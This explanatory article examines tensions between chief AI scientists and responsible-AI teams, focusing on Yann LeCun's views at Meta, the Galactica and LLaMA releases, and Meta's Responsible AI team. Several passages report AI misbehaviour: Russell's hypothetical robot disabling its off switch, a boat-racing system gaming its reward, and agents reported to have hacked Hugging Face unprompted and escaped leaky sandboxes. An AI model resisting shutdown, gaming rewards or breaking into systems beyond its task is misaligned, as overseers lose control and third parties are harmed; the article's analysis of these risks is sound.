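# How chief AI scientists and responsible-AI teams come into conflict inside technology companies

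## What a chief AI scientist and a responsible-AI team each do

Large technology companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually employ a senior researcher, usually called the chief AI scientist or chief scientist, who sets the direction of their AI research or represents it in public. Many also have a responsible-AI team, sometimes called an AI ethics team, which looks for harms such as bias, misinformation and misuse in the company's AI systems and tries to reduce them. The two can come into conflict because the scientist's work leads to new systems and the team's work can delay or change them. At Facebook's owner, Meta, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun publicly rejected fears of catastrophic AI while the company employed a Responsible AI team.

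### Three kinds of research leader

A chief scientist with line authority can have much more power than one without it. Line authority is the formal power to direct a person's or team's work, budget and employment.

Some research leaders manage few people. They advise the company's executives and speak for the company to governments, journalists and other scientists. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, moved towards a post of this kind in 2026, when he became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, he wrote in a memo that he would set aside "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to make time for "big picture" projects. He remains DeepMind's chair, but someone else now runs the laboratory.

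Other leaders run the research division itself, choosing projects, hiring researchers and allocating computers. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, is closer to this description. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it credited him with running many of its most important projects and with leading the development of its GPT-4 model as director of research.

A company can also put one person in charge of both the research and the staff who check it. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI would replace its departing head of safety with an executive responsible for both research and safety teams.

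A leader who only represents the company has little influence over a responsible-AI team beyond persuasion. A leader who runs research can withhold engineers and computers from the team or ignore its advice, but cannot close it if it reports to another executive. A leader who manages the team can shrink, move or abolish it, but can also protect it from everyone else. However, when a test result threatens to delay a model, that leader is responsible for both the model and the test, and the team has no manager of equal rank to argue its side.

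### The work of a responsible-AI team

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who did responsible-AI work at eight companies. Half worked at social media firms and half at firms that mainly serve businesses. Ten were product or project managers, nine were engineers and only four were researchers. The interviewees measured harms, wrote guidance for product teams, audited systems internally and attacked systems on purpose to find out how they fail ("red-teaming").

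Much of a responsible-AI team's work is slow and technical. A team might devise a fairness measure, try it on one product and build it into the platform engineers use to compare two versions of a feature, so that fairness results appear beside business results. Academic methods often assume that a company knows its users' race or sex. When a company lacked this information, some staff used language, region or postcode as a substitute. Others made inventories of their company's models and found that nobody fully understood some of them because the original developers had left.

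The interviewees had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a harm doesn't interfere with anyone's plans, but fixing it may take up a product team's time or drive away users.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Safety teams do a different job from responsible-AI teams, though companies use overlapping names for them. Safety teams test for or research severe risks from advanced models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Existential risk is narrower and means the risk of human extinction or its equivalent.

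The two kinds of team draw on two research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the safety community as concerned with robustness, alignment (making a system pursue its makers' aims) and long-term existential risk. The ethics community has given priority to fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar split in 3,555 research papers. Ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from new AI capabilities.

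They also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure probably overstates the hostility, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score even if its authors had no reason to mention it. The two literatures share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the field as covering only or mainly catastrophic harms, and argues against drawing a sharp line between those harms and others. Misuse, for example, ranges from fraudulent emails to help with a biological weapon, and a company could reasonably give parts of it to either team.

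Even so, a person can consistently dismiss catastrophic risk and take present harms seriously, because claims about each rest on different evidence. A claim about present harm concerns an existing system, so anyone with access to the system can test it. One example is the claim that a face-recognition program makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people. The usual argument that people could lose control of AI depends on predictions that future systems will be far more capable, that they will act against their makers' intentions, and that safeguards will fail to stop them. A scientist who thinks present methods will never produce such a system has grounds to reject that argument, but those grounds have no bearing on the face-recognition program's error rate. The same scientist might still worry about people using AI to build weapons, since that danger does not require a machine with aims of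 its own. A person can also fear catastrophe and care little about bias.

A scientist's remarks about extinction are therefore weak evidence of what that scientist thinks of a responsible-AI team, but they are still slightly relevant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, and a research leader who thinks all talk of risk is exaggerated may not distinguish between the people who work on each kind of risk.

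### Where the two roles meet

The scientist and the team deal with each other mainly on five matters: publication review, release decisions, staff and computing power, the team's standing among engineers, and public statements.

Publication review is a company's internal approval of research papers before submission or publication. A research leader may be responsible for the quality of everything published under the company's name, while researchers on a responsible-AI team may write papers that criticize the company's own technology. Conflict can arise when a manager tells the researchers to withdraw or soften a paper and they suspect a commercial motive.

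A release decision determines whether a model or product becomes available, and on what terms. In the more established procedures that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, a product passes several checkpoints, including a responsible-AI review alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. The product team submits risk assessments and test results, and the ethics staff work out which changes must come before launch and which can wait for a later version. Postponing changes is riskier with open weights. The company publishes the model's trained parameters so that others can download, run and alter it, and it cannot recall the copies. Conflict arises when the responsible-AI team asks for a delay or restriction and the chief scientist argues for release as planned.

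Neither the chief AI scientist nor the responsible-AI team necessarily has authority over products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that product managers held that authority and controlled the time and resources for a launch. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that the instructions three months before a major launch were, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

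Disputes over staff and computing power are less visible. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues asked whether there was money to replace a faulty dataset, or even time and people to evaluate fairness. Where the company had set nothing aside, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay from their own budgets. Tests on large models also need processors that the company could use to train the next model. A research leader might assign to a new model the people or processors that the responsible-AI team needs for its tests.

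Most responsible-AI teams cannot give orders, so they depend heavily on their standing among engineers. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she had to contact engineers for help but "can't ping them too much". Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. A director at a large company, who did not work on ethics himself, had never consulted its fairness team and bristled at the suggestion. A respected chief scientist may be able to improve or damage the team's standing without issuing any instruction. In the worst case, the scientist belittles the team's concerns and engineers stop answering its requests.

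The roles of the chief scientist and the responsible-AI team overlap most visibly in public statements. Conflict arises when the scientist tells the public that a risk is imaginary while colleagues work full time to reduce it, or when a team member publicly contradicts the company. Chief scientists are freer to speak than team members. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and obtained 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Outsiders therefore know much more about what chief scientists think than about what the teams think, and can easily overestimate the influence of the opinions that are made public.

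### Central teams and embedded staff

Companies organise responsible-AI work in two basic ways. They can make a central team responsible for risk across the company, or embed risk specialists in the product or model teams whose work they check.

The usual argument for a central responsible-AI (RAI) team is that it can notice when several products share one faulty model, and can object because its manager has no launch date to meet. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, half of a panel of 12 experts agreed that one function should manage the work, but 11 of the 12 gave answers that combined central and product-team control, typically with a central group that sets standards and product teams that apply them. The chipmaker Intel, for example, has a council that reviews AI projects throughout their life, and a researcher there recommended supporting it with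 a network of "champions" in the business units. One panellist objected that a single route of control is a handicap on complex projects. These are opinions rather than measurements, and several panellists came from companies whose main business is not building AI, such as the clothing retailer H&M.

The argument for embedding is that people close to the work can change it early. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) points out that non-technical staff who lack close contact with engineers have limited ability to understand or modify a system. The later interviews support this. Staff inside product or engineering divisions told Ahlawat and colleagues that they learned more about coming products and could plan around them. Ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues had good experiences when they joined at the design stage, but product teams often called them in after training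 a model, when any serious change meant rushing to meet the deadline.

Both arrangements have drawbacks. An embedded specialist may report to the manager whose launch an objection would delay, and sees little of other products. A central team may have no influence over any product. A member of one such team told Ahlawat and colleagues that it had managers, engineers and designers but no product, and had to find some to work on. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team will have responsibility without authority unless the company spells out what it may decide. Either arrangement can also suffer from weak and unaccountable decision-making, which Ahlawat and colleagues identify as a major obstacle, drawing on *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study of which organisational structures help or hinder responsible-AI work.

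A company that breaks up a central responsible-AI team can describe the change as embedding its staff in product teams, and sometimes that will be accurate. The useful details are how many of the staff still work on risk, whom they report to, and whether anyone outside the product team can still stop a release. Outside audits and board oversight can also preserve that power to object.

### Opinion, formal power and decisions by others

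The same question applies to every company that has closed, moved or reduced its responsible-AI team: did the change result from the chief scientist's views, the scientist's formal power, or a decision by others?

If the scientist's view of the team's work mattered, there should be some sign that the scientist argued against the work and persuaded the people who made the decision. Formal power is easier to check. It depends on whether the scientist was in the team's reporting line, the chain of managers from the team up to the chief executive or the board, and used that position. A scientist with that power might close a team for budget reasons while agreeing with all its findings. If others made the decision, the evidence should point to a chief executive, a head of product or a round of cost-cutting that also hit unrelated teams. These explanations can combine, as when a scientist with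 authority over a team acts on a low opinion of it.

When a company closes a responsible-AI team in a year of general layoffs, a chief scientist's dismissive remarks that year may have had nothing to do with it, and the timing alone proves little. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought their teams' survival depended on the support of senior executives and on the company's finances, and several of them lost their jobs before or after the interviews.

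## Yann LeCun at Meta: his case against AI risk and his influence on releases

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

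LeCun argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He also argues that engineers can build safety into AI as they develop it, and that control of AI by a few companies is a greater danger than open models. He made most of these arguments to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, but the claim about domination comes from other statements. His written evidence is *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), and his answers to the senators appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

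### Language models and human-level intelligence

A large language model (LLM) learns by filling in missing words in text, and can then answer questions or write essays. LeCun told the senators that people may mistake this fluency for human-level intelligence. A child readily learns to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, he wrote, but AI researchers had not yet built a domestic robot that could do the same. Under questioning he said that current models could neither plan nor reason, and that a model that appears to plan is retrieving a plan from its training and adapting it. Programs that play Go, poker or the board game Diplomacy do plan, but only within the game.

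LeCun's objection is to one method, and he expects machines to match human intelligence eventually. He asked the senators to imagine that happening in "a decade or two", but added that the number might be wrong. Everyone would then have artificial assistants, he said, possibly smarter than themselves. He thinks it is too early to worry about controlling such machines. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) quotes a 2024 post in which he wrote that researchers first needed some hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat".

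Many researchers share his doubts about the method. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29.

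Bengio's reply is about how much time is left. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told another Senate committee, two months before LeCun's appearance, that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence, which researchers had previously thought was decades or even centuries away. In a summary on his website, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, he wrote that the leap made by systems such as ChatGPT had surprised and concerned him and many others. LeCun also told senators that LLMs had worked better than he expected. If the people who invented the methods misjudged their progress once, they could do so again, and safety research that takes years would then start too late. LeCun's house-cat remark assumes that researchers will foresee a dangerous system in time to prepare for it.

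Events since 2023 have weakened the flat claim that such systems cannot plan. In July 2026, Forlini reports, software agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. Such an intrusion takes a series of steps, each chosen in light of the last. LeCun could reply that the planning came from the tools and further training developers had given these agents. However, he has narrowed his own claim. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him as saying in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

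Those are large exceptions, since AI companies build their models by writing software. But success in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, neither confirms nor refutes LeCun's main prediction. He said in Seoul that AI that depends on learned information does not understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what to do next.

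### Whether a machine would want control

LeCun holds that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution and does not follow from intelligence, an argument he made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*. People evolved in groups where survival and status depended on competing with others. A machine has no such history, so it would have no drive for power unless somebody built one in.

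Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered LeCun in a public exchange that year. He argued that a machine can resist control without any drive for power, because being switched off would prevent it from doing its task. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone, but rises to 1 if it can disable the switch without penalty. A machine that only maximises its score will therefore disable the switch whenever *p* is above zero.

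Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Russell later testified with Bengio at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2023).

The example shows that a machine can become dangerous without wanting power, but not that real systems will behave this way. The robot has one goal, understands the switch and can reach it, and its designers forgot to penalise interference. LeCun replied in 2019 that competent designers would not build such a machine, and could add to its objective when they saw bad behaviour. Of the experts Field surveyed, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

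In his October 2026 interview with Forlini, LeCun said of the Hugging Face attack, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." That explanation is closer to Russell's argument than LeCun may have intended. If he is right, the agents broke into another company's systems without any wish to dominate anyone. LeCun and Russell could agree on that and still disagree about how easily engineers can prevent another such attack.

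### Building safety in

LeCun's answer to that problem is a design he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would plan its whole answer or action to satisfy a set of constraints and guardrails, whereas an LLM produces one word after another. He told the senators that these systems would be smarter than current ones but easier to control, and that they would probably arrive over the next decade. He could not say exactly when, because they were still a research topic.

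Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, described how this kind of design can go wrong. Programmers used points as a reward to train a system to race a boat through a video game course. As Ding told it, the system learned that the quickest way to gain points was to crash the boat. Everyone involved was trying to do the right thing, he said, and the accident still happened. Russell argues more generally that a machine that plans well will exploit any gap between the objective its makers wrote down and what they wanted. Better planning therefore makes a badly written objective more dangerous, and LeCun's guardrails would have to cover behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

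LeCun expects engineers to find the gaps gradually. In Seoul he said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. He also said that progress comes step by step in many fields, so a machine able to rule humanity could not appear suddenly, and that developers can adjust LLMs to stop them giving dangerous answers. The comparison with aircraft depends on those standards existing. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the third witness in September 2023, suggested that AI needed something like the US Food and Drug Administration. He thought it would take at least a generation to settle what companies must report and how inspectors should check it.

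LeCun's remarks to Forlini also suggest that companies may not do what he thinks they can. He called the 2026 incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He also said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week, but gave it as a main reason why AI might cause great harm. The failures, which LeCun treats as proof that the problem has an ordinary solution, are at least as good evidence that some of the richest AI companies have not applied it.

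### Open models and concentrated control

LeCun argues for openness because he expects everyone to have an AI assistant. He told the senators that if people deal with the whole digital world through AI, those systems will become the store of all human knowledge. That store "cannot be proprietary", he said, because that would be too dangerous. He argued that no single company could train a system on every language and culture, so people around the world would have to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia.

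LeCun also made practical arguments for open models. He compared basic AI models to the software that runs the internet, which began as commercial products and later became open because open software was more secure and easier to adapt. He argued that outsiders who can examine a model can find its weaknesses, and that openness would help American companies stay ahead because new ideas would spread faster among them. He did not want a law requiring open models and accepted that some should remain private. He opposed rules that would make the basic technology too restricted to share, but accepted regulation of finished products, such as driver assistance or software that reads medical scans.

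Ding agreed that openness helps shared technical foundations spread, but he was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's model on its own computers and gave developers access through an interface, which let it set rules and refuse users, including developers in China. Ding also mentioned a proposal to let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training. Hinton has objected that the main obstacle to misuse is the cost of training a large model, and that open weights remove it because retraining an existing model for harmful purposes is much cheaper.

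LeCun replied that good people with AI greatly outnumber bad people with AI, and have better education and more resources. This argument is more persuasive for harms such as spam and false accounts, where defenders can lose often and still improve, than for an attack that has to succeed only once, such as the release of a new disease. LeCun also did not try to compare the likelihood or scale of the two dangers. A person could accept everything he said about monopoly and still think some models are too dangerous to publish.

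### The harms he accepts

LeCun took present harms seriously in his statements to the Senate. He wrote that people would use AI for bad ends, including misinformation and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). He also discussed deepfakes, attempts to corrupt elections and the spread of child sexual abuse material. He said one of Meta's aims was to protect against statistical bias. When Senator Ron Wyden described a bill that would make companies test AI for harmful bias, LeCun said he didn't know its details but that its principles matched his own thinking and Meta's. He warned that LLMs were too unreliable to use for military planning.

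He tends to present AI as the remedy for these harms. He said that social networks had side effects their makers failed to predict, perhaps out of naivety, but that companies fixed most of them as soon as possible, largely with AI that detects and removes bad content. He was also too confident about privacy. He told Wyden that because LLMs learn from publicly available data, there was "no possibility of any kind of privacy invasion". But public web pages contain a lot of personal information, and a model can repeat it or combine it in ways the people concerned never expected.

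LeCun's dismissal of catastrophic risk is therefore not a dismissal of responsible-AI work. He might instead disagree with a responsible-AI team about how much present harms should delay a release.

### Why experts disagree

Field's survey offers one explanation for disagreements about existential risk, as the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that others overstated catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and gave safety research more priority. LeCun's arguments mostly fit the "controllable tool" view, and Field cites him as an expert who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

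The least worried respondents also knew least about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement.

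That explanation fits LeCun poorly, since he has debated instrumental convergence with Russell and rejects it. It is also weak in general. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field approached answered, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed anyone's opinion. The tool group may have a different idea of what AI is, which more reading would not necessarily change.

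The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Only 17% said that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. So a research leader can consider catastrophe unlikely and still support colleagues who prepare for it.

### The powers of his post

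LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 as the founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). SiliconANGLE says he became chief AI scientist that year, but LeCun told the Senate that he built and directed FAIR until 2018 and then moved to the new post. His own account is more specific and probably correct. The date matters because he ran a research division before the move and mainly advised one afterward.

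LeCun presumably had line authority over FAIR's researchers when he was its director. He described his later job as setting directions for AI research, advising the company on AI strategy and providing "thought leadership". He mentioned no staff, and wrote that his work "does not involve developing products or policies". He reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, until the company gave him a new manager in 2025.

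None of these accounts places responsible-AI staff under LeCun. He told the Senate that he engaged with "dedicated colleagues" who put guardrails into practice, which suggests that they worked in another part of the company. He probably had no line authority over them while he was chief AI scientist, but this is an inference from how he described his job, and an organisation chart could disprove it.

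The hearing also showed the limits of his job. When Wyden asked about the bias bill, LeCun offered to introduce him to the people at Meta who dealt with legislation. He made similar offers when Wyden asked how the government should account for its use of AI and when Senator Angus King asked whether publishers should be liable for what they produce. Meta also went against his judgement on a matter much closer to his expertise. Smith reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg turned the company towards rapid deployment of LLMs while LeCun publicly argued that they would never reason or plan like people. LeCun may therefore have had less power over Meta's releases than his fame suggested.

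### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Anyone could ask it for a summary, an encyclopedia article or a draft paper. Scientists soon found that it made false statements and invented references in the confident style of real research. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

A team in Meta's AI division built the model, and LeCun did not co-write the paper that introduced it. The team had tested it for stereotypes, offensive language and false answers, and the website warned that the model could make things up. These precautions did little to address the critics' main complaint. Michael Black, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, objected that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative. Readers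 would need to know the subject already to see the mistakes.

LeCun promoted Galactica on Twitter, and when the demo went offline he blamed people for misusing it. This shows that he supported the launch, but not that he approved it or overruled objectors. Ten months later he told senators that LLMs were good at poems and "not very good for producing things that are factually correct". That view gave him a reason to doubt a product that wrote scientific papers. He seems to have thought its errors did little damage, while the critics thought false papers could do real harm to science.

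### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced its research division's LLaMA models in February 2023. LeCun was again not an author of the paper. The researchers tested the models for toxic language, social bias and false answers before release.

Meta did not give the public access to the weights. Senator Martin Heinrich asked LeCun whether the safety team at Meta, or at any other developer, could understand a model's risks well enough to judge whether to release it. LeCun replied that Meta had prohibited commercial use, vetted the people who could download its model and reserved it for researchers and academics so that the company could learn how they used it. He added that other organisations had published open LLMs for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far".

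He left out that within about two weeks of the announcement, someone had put the weights on the internet, where anyone could download them. Vetting recipients could not work once one of them, or anyone who got a copy from them, shared the weights. The three years without serious harm were also weak evidence, because the earlier models were less capable than LLaMA, and people wanted LLaMA because it could do more.

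In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They criticised the lack of safeguards and asked how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse before it distributed the model. At the September hearing the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, recalled that a White House science official had recently said people could now build a version of a large language model for "pennies on the dollar", possibly because of releases such as LLaMA.

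LeCun used "we" when he described the decision, which might mean that he took part in it or only that he was speaking for his employer. The restrictions suggest that he did not impose his views on the company. A chief scientist who wanted open models and could order their release probably would not have chosen a licence that excluded businesses and admitted only approved researchers. He may have agreed to it as a first test, as he told Heinrich, or others may have insisted on caution.

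### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with open weights and a licence that allowed commercial use. LeCun told Heinrich that this time the company had followed "a very thorough process". Staff removed the most toxic and controversial material from the training data. A group independent of the model's builders then spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content, and engineers adjusted the model to correct the faults. LeCun said the Responsible AI group's duties included this kind of testing. Meta also gave the model to friendly hackers at the DEF CON security conference and offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses.

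This was more safety work than he described for the first LLaMA, but some of it came too late to affect the decision. DEF CON took place in August, when the public could already download the weights. Hackers there could help Meta correct later versions, but not the copies people had downloaded. LeCun said the open-source community's reports were making the systems safer "all the time", which is true only for users who adopt the corrections.

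Heinrich had asked whether such teams could judge if a release was a good idea, and LeCun answered with a list of tests. He described a clear role for the Responsible AI group in testing, but he did not say what would have happened if the group had asked for a delay. Because the testers were independent of the builders, nobody on the model team could tell them what to find, but that independence did not by itself give them the power to stop a release.

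LeCun did not tell the senators who decided to release Llama 2. Zuckerberg announced the release himself, together with a partnership with Microsoft, which suggests that the decision was his as chief executive. LeCun told the committee that openness was what he was arguing for "personally and also Meta's policy", so the company did what he wanted. He advised it on strategy, and his reputation among researchers would have given his advice weight. But Meta had commercial reasons to publish the model whatever he thought. In his written evidence he said that an open model creates an industry standard, and a company gains a great deal when other businesses build on its technology. It also receives free testing and improvements. It is plausible that LeCun helped to persuade Zuckerberg, but nothing he told the Senate shows that Meta would have kept Llama 2 closed without him.

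The senators objected more to Meta's right to decide alone than to the tests. Warner said that talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of social media companies in the 1990s, which had promised to work out the guardrails afterwards. He argued that if Facebook had tested its first product in the same way, it would have found that the site brought people together but would have missed its effects on mental health and Russia's use of it to spread propaganda. He worried most about AI that could undermine trust in elections and financial markets. Senator James Lankford pointed out that Alibaba, a Chinese company, was a cloud partner of Meta. LeCun replied that Meta did not operate in China and that Alibaba offered Llama 2 to customers outside the country.

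Warner had concerns about openness, but users had quickly got round the protections on ChatGPT, a closed system, and he thought this might be an argument for letting more outsiders test models. He also doubted that companies should be the only judges of their own risks. LeCun answered that this is why products are regulated when they go on the market. Llama 2 was mainly a base for other people's products, so by his reasoning regulators would begin work after the release that worried the senators.

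### What his statements could do to colleagues

LeCun spoke to the Senate for Meta as well as for himself, and his testimony included the company's support for the voluntary AI safety commitments it had made to the White House. His remarks about house cats were his own, as were his harshest comments, which he made to Forlini in October 2026, after he had left Meta. He said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", then explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose followers have paid much attention to AI risk. He accused its followers in AI laboratories of "paranoia" and called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". These later comments could not have affected a Meta team in 2023, but they show how little respect he has for some of the people who work on catastrophic risk.

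LeCun's statements while at Meta could have affected his colleagues, though there is no direct evidence that they did. An engineer who heard the company's most distinguished scientist call fears of uncontrollable AI premature might have given less time to a colleague who studied them. A researcher who took those risks seriously might have looked for a job elsewhere. Staff who worked on bias or misinformation had less to fear, since LeCun accepted that those harms were real. He also told a Senate committee that the Responsible AI group's testing had helped make Llama 2 safe. Such teams seldom receive public support like this, but Meta broke up the group later that year.

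LeCun's remark that the harm had not materialised could have damaged responsible-AI teams more than anything he said about extinction. These teams ask for delays because of harm that has not happened yet, so a product manager who wanted to launch on time could have used the same argument against almost any such request.

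## Meta's Responsible AI team and its break-up in 2023

The Responsible AI group that LeCun praised to the Senate began in April 2018 with five people, when Meta was still called Facebook. The month before, the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society.

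In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the journalist Karen Hao (2021) pieced together the team's early years from regular video calls with Quiñonero and interviews with executives, outside experts, and current and former employees. Many spoke only anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation.

### Origins and first aims

Quiñonero had helped build the systems he now had to examine. He joined Facebook in 2012 and led a team that trained models to predict which ads a person would click. The company then used the same methods to choose the posts in each user's news feed. Three months after LeCun arrived to run FAIR, Quiñonero took charge of a sister group that put AI into products. Few people knew Facebook's algorithms better, but he may have found it harder than an outsider would to conclude that they were harmful.

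The new team called itself the Society and AI Lab. Its members planned to write guidelines for product teams and hoped to become a central team that would evaluate AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines. One early proposal was to use software that detects opinions in text to find comments expressing extreme views. Facebook would hide those comments by default, but readers could reveal them.

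Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow. The team received few resources at first, and many of its ideas were not implemented. Nothing in her account suggests that the team ever gained the power to stop a project.

In 2020 the lab merged with a data privacy team to form a group called Responsible AI. It started with 30 people and grew to nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of an October 2023 report by the news site Insider. The group and FAIR both belonged to the company's central AI organisation. Jerome Pesenti, a vice-president, ran that organisation, so the group reported up to him and apparently not to LeCun.

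### Why the team worked on bias

In August 2018 Trump and other Republican leaders accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservative opinions. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about bias in AI and how to remove it from the models that moderate content, met him for the first time since the team began. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team received more money and staff. Rachad Alao, who joined as its engineering director the next year, told Hao that the company's leaders had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work quickly.

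Hao argued that Facebook's leaders favoured work on bias because it protected the company's growth by answering the Republicans' complaints and potentially helping Facebook avoid regulation. Work on misinformation threatened growth because of how the company chose its algorithms. Engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and measured engagement, meaning how often those users liked, commented on or shared posts. If the model reduced engagement too much, they discarded it. People engage heavily with outrageous posts, so a model that showed them fewer popular falsehoods could easily fail the test.

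Facebook's leaders had evidence of this conflict. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force that found that maximising engagement correlated with political polarisation. It concluded that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, and described some of its proposals as "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of them. In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules.

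His remedy was to train more AI to detect such posts and show them to fewer people. Hao objected that a detector needs thousands of examples of a new kind of falsehood before it can recognise that kind, and that the recommendation models meanwhile promote whatever the detector misses. The Responsible AI team might have tried to change the recommendation models, but its managers never gave it that task. Hao checked a full list of Facebook's other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation and found that no other team had the task either.

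Facebook disputed her account of its motives. A spokesperson told her, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." The company also said several teams dealt with misinformation, each in its own part of the platform. Quiñonero said misinformation was other teams' job and that his team could not study everything.

Hao's evidence about what the team worked on is stronger than her evidence about why it chose that work. Schroepfer predicted that Congress would soon pass laws on algorithmic discrimination, which supports her claim about regulation. But one founding member, Isabel Kloumann, had brought an early tool for measuring bias with her before Zuckerberg took an interest. Quiñonero was also reading the research on fairness, which by then included well-known findings, such as that a program had wrongly rated Black defendants as more dangerous than white ones. The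 team would probably have worked on bias anyway. Zuckerberg's meeting helps explain why work on bias got funding when the proposal to hide extreme comments did not.

### LeCun's reply to the investigation

LeCun attacked Hao's article on Twitter the day after it appeared. The Next Web (2021) quoted him telling her that it was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He wrote that polarisation was increasing only in the United States, had begun to rise there before Facebook existed, and had fallen in many countries where people used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio.

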